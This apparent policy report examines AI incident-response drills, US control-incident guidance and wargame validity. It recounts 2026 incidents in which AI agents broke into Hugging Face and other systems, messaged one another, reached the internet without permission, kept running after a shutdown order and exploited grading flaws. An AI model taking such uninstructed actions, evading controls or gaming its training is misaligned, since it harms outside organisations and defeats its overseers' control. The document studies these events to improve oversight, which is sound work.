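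The agencies define a control incident as an event in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. An event can count as a control incident even if nobody outside the company is harmed. A near-miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

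Suppose a developer's monitoring team finds that a model in training has an open connection to the internet. The classification depends on how this happened.

- If the model got round a control and opened the connection itself, this is probably a control incident, even if it did nothing online.
- If an attacker had hidden instructions in a file that the model read, the agencies would treat the action as instructed, so it would fall outside the definition.
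- If an engineer had left the connection open by mistake and the model never used it, this could be a near-miss.

Staff would probably not know the cause of an incident when the alert arrived. An exercise should therefore withhold the cause at first, as RAND did in its Robot Insurgency scenario, and record what the company does in the meantime.

The definition covers control incidents, which earlier government exercises tended to leave out. CISA's first exercise with AI companies, in 2024, concerned incidents that jeopardised "the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of AI systems and connected systems, according to SecurityWeek. The AI system is the target in those incidents but the source of a control incident, so the developer has to investigate its own product.

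In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga criticises the guidance for leaving agents hijacked by hidden instructions out of its definition, and for addressing developers and testers rather than the organisations whose systems the agents break into. Mitiga has a commercial interest in those organisations. Still, the criticism suggests a better way to start a drill. The agencies recommend that developers create a channel for reports from affected outsiders, so an organiser could begin with a phone call from a stranger whose server is behaving oddly. The developer would fail if the person who answered treated the call as a routine complaint.

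### What a drill should include

The agencies' one-sentence practice on exercises recommends "drills and simulations" to prepare for control incidents and for detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting them. It leaves each company to decide how often to hold the exercises and whether to warn staff. It doesn't mention commercial pressure, which OpenAI included in its 2023 promise.

The other practices suggest that this pressure would matter when people decide whether to restart agents after a shutdown. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a summary by lawyers at Epstein Becker Green, lists automatic shutdown of the agents involved and a pause for similar ones. Automation makes sense because agents may act faster than people can respond, a danger participants raised at a NIST workshop in May, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road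 Map*. If software stops the agents, the hardest decision left for people is when to restart them.

The agencies want developers to confirm before a restart that their monitors and shutdown mechanisms work and that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident. One way to test the controls is to replay the agent's recorded actions against them. Developers should also document the decision to resume and the risk they are accepting. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, senior leaders should allow work to resume only if they are satisfied with that risk.

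"Satisfied" leaves a lot of room for judgement. By this stage the emergency seems to be over, each further day costs money, and a rival may be about to launch. A drill that ends when the agents stop would test the company's immediate response but miss the decision to restart, which competition is most likely to influence. The organisers should continue until someone signs the restart order, even if that means holding a second session several days later.

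Drills with real agents carry risks. The agencies advise companies to use AI systems to attack their own controls only where stray actions could not harm critical systems. SecureWorld reports that Anthropic's agents reached the open internet this year because of a misconfiguration in a third-party safety evaluation. A fake alert is much safer and is enough to test whether people respond.

More exercises may follow. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at the May workshop discussed tabletop exercises on AI-agent failures. MeriTalk reports that NIST is planning an AI incident group that could use such exercises. An exercise shared by several companies could test whether they would warn one another, which no company can test alone.

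### What the law requires

The federal practices are voluntary, and the main laws on frontier AI rely on written plans and reports of real incidents. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework that covers how they respond to critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary too, but signing it can help companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. None of the three expressly requires a developer to rehearse an incident.

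| Rules | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Exercises | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | No express duty | Binding |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | No express duty | Binding once in force |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No express duty | Voluntary route to compliance |
| US federal practices | None of their own | Recommended | Voluntary |

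A company could pass every check on its documents without knowing whether its staff can follow them. The mystery-patient drills in New York revealed this problem in hospitals. Reporting deadlines also apply only after something has gone wrong, while a drill can reveal a missing phone number beforehand.

SB 53 can indirectly make exercises binding. California can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own published framework, so a company that promised two drills a year in its framework would have to hold them. Unfortunately, the risk of a fine also gives the company's lawyers a reason to leave that promise out of the framework.

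National Law Review predicts that the federal practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably. A developer that never held a drill might then have to explain why in court, and one that held a drill but ignored the findings might look even worse. Companies that worry about this may prefer exercises that are unlikely to reveal serious problems.

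### Confidentiality against publication

Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green advise companies to have a lawyer direct incident investigations and after-action reports where appropriate. This helps preserve legal privilege, which can stop an opponent in a lawsuit from obtaining the resulting material. The federal guidance doesn't address privilege. If companies also put their exercises under a lawyer's direction, outsiders may never see the results.

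Companies have good reasons for some secrecy. An engineer is more likely to admit ignoring an alert if the admission won't appear in a newspaper or a court filing. A detailed report could also show attackers where the company is weak. AI agents might exploit the same information. The agencies tell developers to expect that agents will often find and use vulnerabilities.

Publication might also change what players decide. A chief executive who knows the result will become public has an extra reason to order a halt in the exercise, because it looks responsible. The published figure would then overstate how readily the company would stop in a real incident. This seems a more serious problem than a cautious debrief, because it affects the decision the exercise is meant to reveal.

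Complete secrecy also has drawbacks. The company can release only flattering results, and outsiders can't press it to fix the problems it found. Parliament's auditors published their account of the British Treasury's slow response to its 2004 exercise only after Northern Rock had failed. Secrecy doesn't guarantee candour either, since an engineer may worry more about a manager in the room than about a journalist.

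Developers could share exercise results with the government and with one another. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes information sharing, a continuing exchange for learning and prevention, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a government body. Exercise results fit better under information sharing. The agencies already invite companies to share control incidents and near-misses voluntarily, but a failed drill is usually neither, because no real agent came close to escaping. The agencies would therefore need to ask for drill results separately.

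A government body could then publish combined findings without naming companies, as the Bank of England does with themes from its cyber stress tests. This hides identities less well when few companies take part. The New York study covered 49 emergency departments, so its overall pass rate did not show how any one of them performed. If four AI developers took part and the report said that one had kept training, journalists would quickly start guessing which one. Pooling results over several years would make guessing harder but delay publication.

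Another possibility is an outside observer. The agencies recommend that developers work with independent auditors to assess their controls and monitoring, and an auditor could attend the drills too. Before each drill, the company and the auditor would agree on a few facts to publish whatever happened:

- the date and the type of incident;
- whether the people with real authority took part;
- whether the scenario included a rival about to launch;
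- how many problems from earlier exercises remained unfixed.

Names and technical weaknesses would stay private. The company could have a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, to make repairs before publication, but publication should go ahead on time even if the repairs were unfinished. An auditor who depends on the company for fees might still be lenient, so someone else should write the scenario.

The decision to halt or continue should stay off the public list, at least at first, because players would be tempted to choose whatever looked best. The auditor could instead report the decision to researchers who were collecting results from several developers and had agreed not to identify them. Outsiders would know soon after each drill whether the company was rehearsing seriously, but they would learn how often developers halted only once there were enough results.

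## What AI developers did in the incidents of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about their exercises, but both have given accounts, with dates, of how they responded when their models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. Researchers can compare these accounts with what the companies had promised and with how players behaved in the AI games. The companies wrote most of the record themselves, so it is more reliable where an outside organisation saw the same events.

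### The weeks before OpenAI knew

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes several warnings that came before the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed that agents (AI models working through tasks on their own) were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. The report's account of May does not mention any escalation.

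On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a test of the models' hacking ability, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The monitoring had worked and the responders had found the right source, but the decision that followed was the weak point. OpenAI would have passed an exercise that checked only detection.

Late on 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal software service. The next day responders found signs that someone had gained administrator-level control of the service, so they took it offline and began repairs. OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's developer on 6 July and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the agents' messages mattered. The company seems to have treated the episode as a software flaw, which it fixed quickly, and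 missed what the episode showed about the models.

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, it said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

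An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its agents again, and at first nobody saw a connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored, and they contacted Hugging Face. It had already replaced two of those passwords and keys after the attack and had found one of OpenAI's addresses in its records. OpenAI stopped the tests and disclosed its role on 21 July.

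Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July staff reported that they had stopped all work using the family of models mainly responsible, but on 29 July they found another version still running. A player in a tabletop exercise can order a shutdown and assume that it happened, so only a drill on real systems would reveal this kind of problem.

OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the staff on duty on 27 June also received an alert and let the test continue. A new rule in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) more directly addresses the decision whether to stop a test. If the system raises one of its most serious alerts and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule's effect will depend heavily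 on what staff count as a false alert. The staff in June knew that a hacking test had caused the alert, and a tired engineer might accept that as an innocent explanation.

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the part of the incident that took place from 7 to 13 July. Outsiders must therefore rely mainly on OpenAI for information about the decision of 27 June and the shutdowns after 20 July. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how the company also revised its first public account, for example by adding that agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. Dubach reasonably argues that dated corrections are a sign of honest reporting, but they also show that a company's first account of an incident can be incomplete.

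### OpenAI's summer pause and the Astra release

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems. It then reviewed each job before letting it resume. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, its next major model, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

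The two-week pause in reinforcement learning became public on 18 August. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and most product work continued. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI released the model two days later. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra a "generational leap" and said people might eventually see it as the arrival of artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

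OpenAI slowed down while under commercial pressure. Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, reported that OpenAI's second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, compared with more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic, and that some shareholders were disappointed. Both companies were also preparing to go public. OpenAI's decision is evidence against the simplest version of the worry about competition, that no company will pause while a rival is ahead or close behind.

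However, most of the disruption from the pause would come later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect releases further in the future. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but still released the model about six weeks after the company linked its agents to the attack.

OpenAI says the security work caused "great cost and delays" but has not published a total. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is at most about 0.2% of the company's revenue for the quarter. Lost research time probably cost far more. The new monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers, which is an ongoing expense, unlike the cost of a pause.

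### Anthropic's quieter pauses

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported an incident from its testing. The institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions, most by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

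Anthropic stopped outside groups from testing the hacking ability of its unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own tests too. For several weeks, it also suspended the riskier reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks. Anthropic disclosed these pauses on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By then, most of the training had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring.

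When Anthropic argued on 14 August that its most capable models needed no pause, it had probably already suspended some of their training. The two positions are compatible, because Anthropic was pausing particular environments and could continue with the rest. But because the disclosure was delayed, an outsider comparing the two companies in mid-August would have thought only one had paused, when both probably had.

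The same post revealed decisions Anthropic had made before any public incident. In February the company discarded three days of training on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, after the model had begun to exploit flaws in how it was graded. In April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features.

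Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions the engineers alongside the pauses that followed the incidents, but Anthropic says the move came months earlier, when it judged that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. If so, a developer may accept a costly delay before a public scandal forces it to, although outsiders learned of this delay only afterwards.

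### The autumn pauses

In September another OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, this time for 11 days. It used teams of agents to look for weaknesses, fixed the ones they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

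Outsiders could check only part of what OpenAI did. On 22 October, METR and Redwood said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones that affected its product safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

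OpenAI also postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety criteria. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use on 17 November. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra therefore kept newer models off the market for only weeks.

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from data. He said that no incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress on safety was unsatisfactory by January. Smaller research projects continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic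 had raised $81.3 billion in a share sale that month, which may have made the delay easier to afford.

The main pauses in training were as follows.

| Company | What stopped | How long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks in summer | To strengthen research systems and monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | To gather evidence on safeguards and model behaviour |
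| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, longer for some | The incidents reported in July and August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October | A research model had reached the internet |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks from November | To meet higher safety standards |

Outsiders can't easily confirm the reasons in the last column. Yicai quotes online commenters who suspected that "paused for safety" could become a convenient explanation for a training run that was going badly. There is no evidence that this happened, but only someone with access to the company's training records could rule it out.

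### How the pauses compare with earlier promises

In February 2026 Anthropic had weakened its commitment to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A reader of the new policy would probably have expected Anthropic to keep training through the summer, with OpenAI close behind.

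Anthropic's new policy no longer required it to pause, but it chose to do so anyway. That choice was easier because OpenAI was slowing down at about the same time. The companies' behaviour in August therefore doesn't show what either would have done if the other had continued at full speed.

Amodei's November announcement offers a better clue to the effect of competition. Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, but Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors and rivals. That is the outlet's interpretation, and Anthropic might instead be trying a short wait first, since Amodei says it may lengthen the period. The 14-day wait is at least three-quarters shorter than the one Amodei recommends, so if competition explains most of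 the gap, it has shortened the delay considerably.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was a better forecast of what the company did. OpenAI restricted work on Astra before declaring its safeguards sufficient, broadly as promised, although the company itself decided what counted as sufficient. The framework bases the decision to halt on a model's capabilities, so it also gave the on-call staff no clear instruction on 27 June, when a model was already misbehaving.

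OpenAI's explanations for its summer pause have not been entirely consistent. In August it played down the link between its new safeguards and Hugging Face, but in September it cited the pause after the incident as an example of its commitment to slow or stop development when it can't make a system safe enough. OpenAI described the pause this way only afterwards, so it is risky to count it as a kept promise.

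### Slow attribution

As in RAND's exercises, it was hard at first to tell who was behind the July attack. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that Hugging Face could not say which model had powered the agents, or whether anyone could download it. OpenAI's admission came five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

The way the companies solved the problem looks less like the exercises. RAND's players had to reason from intelligence reports, whereas OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection within a day once they compared records. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise reproduced the confusion, but it included no developers, who were best placed to resolve it.

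Officials also faced the opposite problem of an AI being suspected without evidence. After outages in November at Microsoft, the US aviation regulator and other organisations, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said that a technology contact thought superintelligence might be responsible. Mullin was 98% certain that the outages were not cyberattacks. Investigations pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a capacity problem, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. An exercise whose hidden cause is an ordinary technical fault would test whether officials can avoid this mistake.

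### Governments that reacted late

Governments mostly responded after the event, as they tended to do in Intelligence Rising. The companies describe the pauses as their own decisions, and the US guidance on such incidents came out only in October. Governments couldn't respond to incidents they didn't know about, and disclosure was sometimes slow. OpenAI's agents reportedly gained access to an Australian Medicare portal in June, the company learned of this in August, and the Australian government was told on 10 September. If those dates are right, OpenAI took between ten days and six weeks to tell the government.

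The UK AI Security Institute is a partial exception, because it caught the misbehaviour in its own tests and didn't need a developer to report it. Slow governments were partly built into Intelligence Rising, so the game's general resemblance to 2026 is weak evidence that it is realistic.

### Pauses and calls to slow down

The pauses don't necessarily contradict Intelligence Rising, in which reportedly no team delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern. Each turn in the game covers two years, so even a six-week delay would be too short to show up. The finding also concerns deploying the most advanced systems at the end of the game, a more extreme decision than any OpenAI or Anthropic has faced.

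Public calls to slow down are even harder to interpret as evidence that companies are not racing, because company players in the game also promoted safety to governments while they raced. Anthropic said in August that the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development, and Amodei now wants safety rules written into US law. Hours after his November essay, Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass humans.

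A fairer test of a company's response is what it gives up. Given the pauses and the engineers Anthropic reassigned, Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* goes too far in suggesting that AI companies call for a slower pace but never follow through. UA.News reports that dozens more Anthropic engineers have moved from improving capabilities to work such as safety and monitoring, and that over 100 other employees will follow. Outsiders can't tell how large a sacrifice this is without knowing how many people still work on capabilities.

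In one run of the AI Futures Project's exercise, companies' tests missed an AI's desire for power. What happened in 2026 was surprisingly similar. In its September follow-up, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The match is imperfect because Anthropic had already described both of the underlying tendencies in earlier reports, so it knew about the problem but not how serious it was.

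Such matches would be easy to find whatever had happened. Both companies paused, so a supporter of Intelligence Rising can point to the groups that agreed to stop, but if the companies had trained through the summer, the same supporter could have pointed to the teams that never delayed. The facilitators' findings are worded too loosely to rule out either outcome, and nobody used the games to record a testable prediction about July 2026. The analysts in the Halden study, by contrast, committed to their predictions before they saw any results.

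The known incidents may also give a misleading picture of how often companies stop work. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Many of these may be trivial, but the public record consists mainly of incidents that became widely known, and a company has more reason to stop when people are watching. To find out how often companies stop, an outsider would also need records of the incidents after which work continued, like the one on 27 June.

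## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The main exercises compare as follows.

| Exercise | Players | In their real jobs? | Runs | Main record | Compared with | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green's role-plays | Mostly students | No | Many, over eight conflicts | Decisions reached | Real decisions | 62% on average |
| Halden simulator | Control-room crews | Yes | 14 crews | Actions and failures | Analysts' predictions | Partial |
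| New York mystery patients | Emergency staff | Yes | 95 | Masking and isolation | Written protocol | 78% passed |
| SIGMA II-64 | Senior US officials | Blue yes, Red no | 1 | Moves and rulings | Vietnam War | Partial |
| Proud Prophet | US officials and military staff | Blue partly, Red no | 1 | Moves and rulings | No such war | Unknown |
| SIGNAL | Mostly the public | No | 426 | Nuclear use | Same game, different weapons | No significant difference |
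| British bank exercise, 2004 | Financial officials | Yes | 1 | Missing powers | Northern Rock, 2007 | Same gap |
| Eligible Receiver 97 | Officials and network staff | Defenders yes | 1 | Detection and coordination | Solar Sunrise, 1998 | Defenders yes, attackers no |
| Intelligence Rising | Often students and trainees | Rarely | 43 | Facilitators' recollections | Pauses of 2026 | Too vague to score |
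| AI Futures exercise | Mixed, some AI researchers | Unclear | More than 30 | No public count | Nothing yet | Unknown |
| Robot Insurgency | Analysts and officials | A few | 4 | Missing plans and capabilities | Nothing yet | Unknown |
| CISA, June 2024 | Agency and company staff | Probably | 1 | No public report | Nothing public | Unknown |

Only the Halden and New York organisers tested people in their real jobs many times. Both tested short, well-defined tasks that many people are trained to do. New York has dozens of emergency departments, so researchers could keep finding staff who didn't expect the drill, whereas an AI developer has one chief executive, whom the same scenario will surprise only once.

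### Scenarios that contain their own answer

Some scenarios push players towards the behaviour being studied, as Intelligence Rising did with racing. Rubel suggests limiting this problem by openly fixing a doubtful condition and studying only what follows from it. For example, designers could decide in advance how an enemy's leaders think, then see how an offensive affects those leaders' willingness to negotiate. They could then change the leaders' attitudes and play again. On this approach, it would be fair to conclude from Intelligence Rising that companies race if the winner takes everything, but not that they race in general.

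This works only if designers notice their own assumptions. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), the report of a working group of experienced wargamers, recommends giving outside reviewers the power to reject an assumption. It also recommends sensitivity analysis, which means changing a doubtful assumption to see whether the result changes.

### Players with the wrong stakes or the wrong job

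Players in an exercise have little to lose. SIGNAL partly addresses this by comparing two games with equally low stakes. Another remedy is to have people do part of the work for real. Rubel points out that in a game about command and control, staff really pass orders and reports to one another, even though the fleet is imaginary. Researchers can treat records of that work much like experimental data.

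Players usually have one real thing at stake, their reputation. Downes-Martin and colleagues list careerism among the obstacles to good games and say that military organisations resist games their own side can lose. An AI executive playing in front of a regulator could protect their reputation by ordering a halt, so a refusal to halt would be more informative than a decision to halt.

The AI Futures exercise best illustrates the problem of players who don't hold the jobs they play. Green's work with students and Robot Insurgency's with analysts suggest that such players can still be useful, but nobody has shown that they can predict an AI company's decisions.

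The working group recommends that sponsors play the opposing side and never their own. This is sensible because people who have spent months defending a plan may see its weaknesses only when they try to defeat it. However, the Contact Energy exercise showed that they may still not accept what they find.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Intelligence Rising's facilitators evaluated their own design, but there is no sign that they suppressed an unwelcome result. Wargamers' standard example of organisers suppressing one is Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million exercise that the US Joint Forces Command ran that summer.

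U.S. Joint Forces Command wanted to use the Millennium Challenge 2002 exercise to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning wars quickly with better information and coordination. According to the command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the exercise combined live and simulated forces and involved more than 13,500 military personnel at 25 locations. General Buck Kernan, who led the command, chose Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, to lead the Red team, and said beforehand that Red could win.

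Blue, the American side, sent an ultimatum and moved its ships into the Gulf. Van Riper struck first, with missiles, low-flying aircraft and speedboats full of explosives. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) reports that 19 American ships sank within about ten minutes, including the aircraft carrier. OODA Loop describes an attack on a fleet of only 16, so the exact number is uncertain. Kernan had the virtual ships refloated because real troops were waiting to practise a landing and some of the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours.

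Refloating the ships was defensible. Rubel defends a similar ruling from 1942, in a Japanese wargame before the Battle of Midway. The umpires revived a carrier that an improbable dice roll had sunk, because they didn't want luck to decide the game. Rubel is more critical of the planners. When someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the fleet, they seem to have ignored the question because a serious answer would have undermined their plan.

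The later rulings in Millennium Challenge are much harder to defend. Van Riper's report on the exercise, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), describes them. From 29 July, five days after the start, the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave orders to Red's forces. When Blue couldn't gather enough strength to attack four islands, the controllers had Red surrender two of them. Blue also failed to find Red's commander in the simulation, so the controllers scripted his location every day until a planned raid killed him. Van Riper found it hard to see how anyone could use scripted events to assess a concept.

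Kernan answered his critics in a September 2002 press briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*. He says that Van Riper had treated an experiment as if it were an exercise, and denies that anyone had decided the results in advance. He also gives reasons to doubt Red's victory. Real ships had to stay in training lanes near the coast, and the computer moved the simulated fleet to match, which put it much closer to shore than the Navy would have chosen. The organisers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences, which had been firing at civilian traffic.

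According to Van Riper's report, a retired naval officer found that Blue's simulated missiles couldn't shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. He removed every hit by an air-launched missile and recalculated the losses, and only one more ship survived. But he didn't move the fleet back out to sea in his recalculation, so the sinking is weak evidence of what would happen to a real fleet.

Van Riper made another observation that depends less on where the ships were. The day before the attack, Red flew a rehearsal with about two-thirds of the planned aircraft and saw no reaction from Blue. Blue's analysts had already noted that Red seemed to be practising a coordinated strike on an important American ship. Blue apparently failed to act on these warning signs, much as OpenAI's on-call staff received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue.

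Neither side of the dispute was neutral. Zenko notes that Van Riper already distrusted the concepts and set out to expose their weaknesses. The command had a policy to defend. It acknowledged in its final report, which Zenko quotes, that Red's freedom shrank until "the end state was scripted". Yet its deputy commander claimed that the exercise had validated the concepts, according to War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming*, by two members of a team that supported the exercise. Kernan was more cautious at his briefing, where he put forward only two of the four main concepts and said that another, effects-based operations, needed more work.

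The best way to counter this threat is to divide the work between different people. War on the Rocks advises that people who develop a concept should neither run the game that tests it nor analyse the results. The Halden study followed a similar rule.

Downes-Martin also says organisers should be especially careful if the sponsor is under career pressure, thinks it already knows the answer, or helps to judge or analyse the game, or if the game is hard to repeat. Most of these warning signs applied to Millennium Challenge. He stresses that they don't prove deception. They would also fit many honest exercises inside AI companies.

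The working group calls a game valid if its objectives suit gaming and drive the design, and the organisers run it as designed and report it honestly. Millennium Challenge fails that test. But a game could pass and still be wrong about the world, because the test doesn't compare it with real events. Gil Cardona, a member of the group, proposes an even weaker standard, under which a game is valid if the sponsor leaves satisfied that the game met its objectives. A game could easily meet that standard even if the sponsor had scripted its own victory.

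### Too few runs

Proud Prophet's ending came from a single run. In a paper for Downes-Martin and colleagues, John Hanley compares a single run to one baseball game, whose score can't be used to predict the score of the next. He still defends single runs, because players argue about many options before choosing one, and observers can learn from the options the players reject. This is a good reason to record the discussion as well as the decision.

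Repeating an exercise helps less than it seems to if the same people keep designing and playing it. Rubel describes a military organisation that combined many wargames by giving more weight to results that came up often. It was counting comments from senior experts, and the same experts tended to attend one game after another.

Similar results can also have different causes. Rubel imagines two games in which the same type of warship sinks. In one, the umpires were testing the ship's defences, while in the other they sank ships only to see how staff reported the losses, so it would be a mistake to add the sinkings together. The same caution applies to combining results from RAND's reports.

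### Vague findings and forgotten failures

Intelligence Rising's findings were too vague to test against the events of 2026. Downes-Martin and colleagues list overly general objectives among the ways a dishonest organiser could hide a bias, though vagueness can also be innocent. Specific predictions made in advance, as at Halden, avoid this vagueness.

People also remember the games that resembled later events. Murphy (2017), in *Wargames & the Scientific Method*, repeats Admiral Nimitz's remark that, because of the wargames at the US Naval War College, nothing in the Pacific war surprised the Navy except kamikaze attacks. The college played many games before the war, so some were likely to resemble it. Rubel adds that the games of the 1920s and 1930s repeatedly indicated that the Navy would need island bases on the way to the Philippines. Even so, the Navy took many years to give up its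 plan to sail there directly.

Millennium Challenge has a similar reputation. The National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024) quotes a claim that its findings foreshadowed the difficulties of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That may be true of some findings, but the exercise became famous for the sinking of a fleet, which had no counterpart in the invasion.

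The only good remedy is a full list of exercises, including those that predicted nothing. Downes-Martin and colleagues suggest keeping a game's data in an outside archive that logs every change. If organisers also registered each exercise there before it began, researchers could count how many predicted nothing. Voluntary release can take years. The Pentagon declassified part of Van Riper's report in 2024, eleven years after a researcher asked for it.

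### Three kinds of claim

Rubel calls the knowledge that wargames produce "indicative". A game can indicate what might happen and why, but someone still has to judge whether its results apply outside the game. How much evidence an exercise must provide depends on the claim it is meant to support.

| Claim | What it needs | Exercises for which this is the strongest claim |
|---|---|---|
| A gap exists | One run, plus a check outside the exercise | British bank exercise, Eligible Receiver 97, CISA, Robot Insurgency, SIGMA II-64, Proud Prophet, Millennium Challenge, Intelligence Rising, AI Futures |
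| A factor changes behaviour | Repeated runs that differ only in that factor | SIGNAL |
| An organisation will act in a given way | A record of results against real conduct | Mystery patients; with limits, Green's role-plays and Halden |

One run of an exercise is enough to show a gap because people can then confirm it from other evidence. Rubel mentions a wargame which revealed that none of the US armed services had invested enough in suppressing air defences to support an early airborne assault. Anyone with access to the services' budgets and equipment could confirm this. British officials could likewise check the law on failing banks after their 2004 exercise.

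SIGMA II-64, Proud Prophet, Millennium Challenge and the two AI games support a weaker version of this claim. They suggest how a plan or safeguard might fail, but nobody can look up whether it would. Robot Insurgency falls in between, because officials can check whether a plan exists but not whether it would have helped.

Wargamers disagree about whether games can support the second kind of claim. Rubel accepts the common view that wargames can't prove anything, while Murphy argues that they can test hypotheses. But Rubel also accepts that simple games, run many times, can yield valid statistics, which narrows the disagreement. Goldblum and Reddie also want other teams to be able to repeat the experiment.

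SIGNAL's design can support a claim about the effect of changing one feature of a game, although its main result was not statistically significant. Nobody has published a set of runs of the AI games that differ in only one respect, so those games can't support such a claim.

Another advantage of simple games is that errors have fewer places to build up. Hanley cites a rule that multiplies the typical error in one variable by the square root of the number of variables. By this rule, a simulation with 5,000 random variables, each wrong by about 10%, could be wrong by a factor of about seven, since 0.1 × √5,000 ≈ 7.

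Few exercises support a claim about what an organisation will do. The mystery-patient drills come closest because they recorded ordinary conduct. Green's results were compared with real decisions, but they cover a method and a handful of disputes rather than any one organisation. Halden's results come only from a simulator. Eligible Receiver 97's findings were borne out by one real attack, which is too few to rely on.

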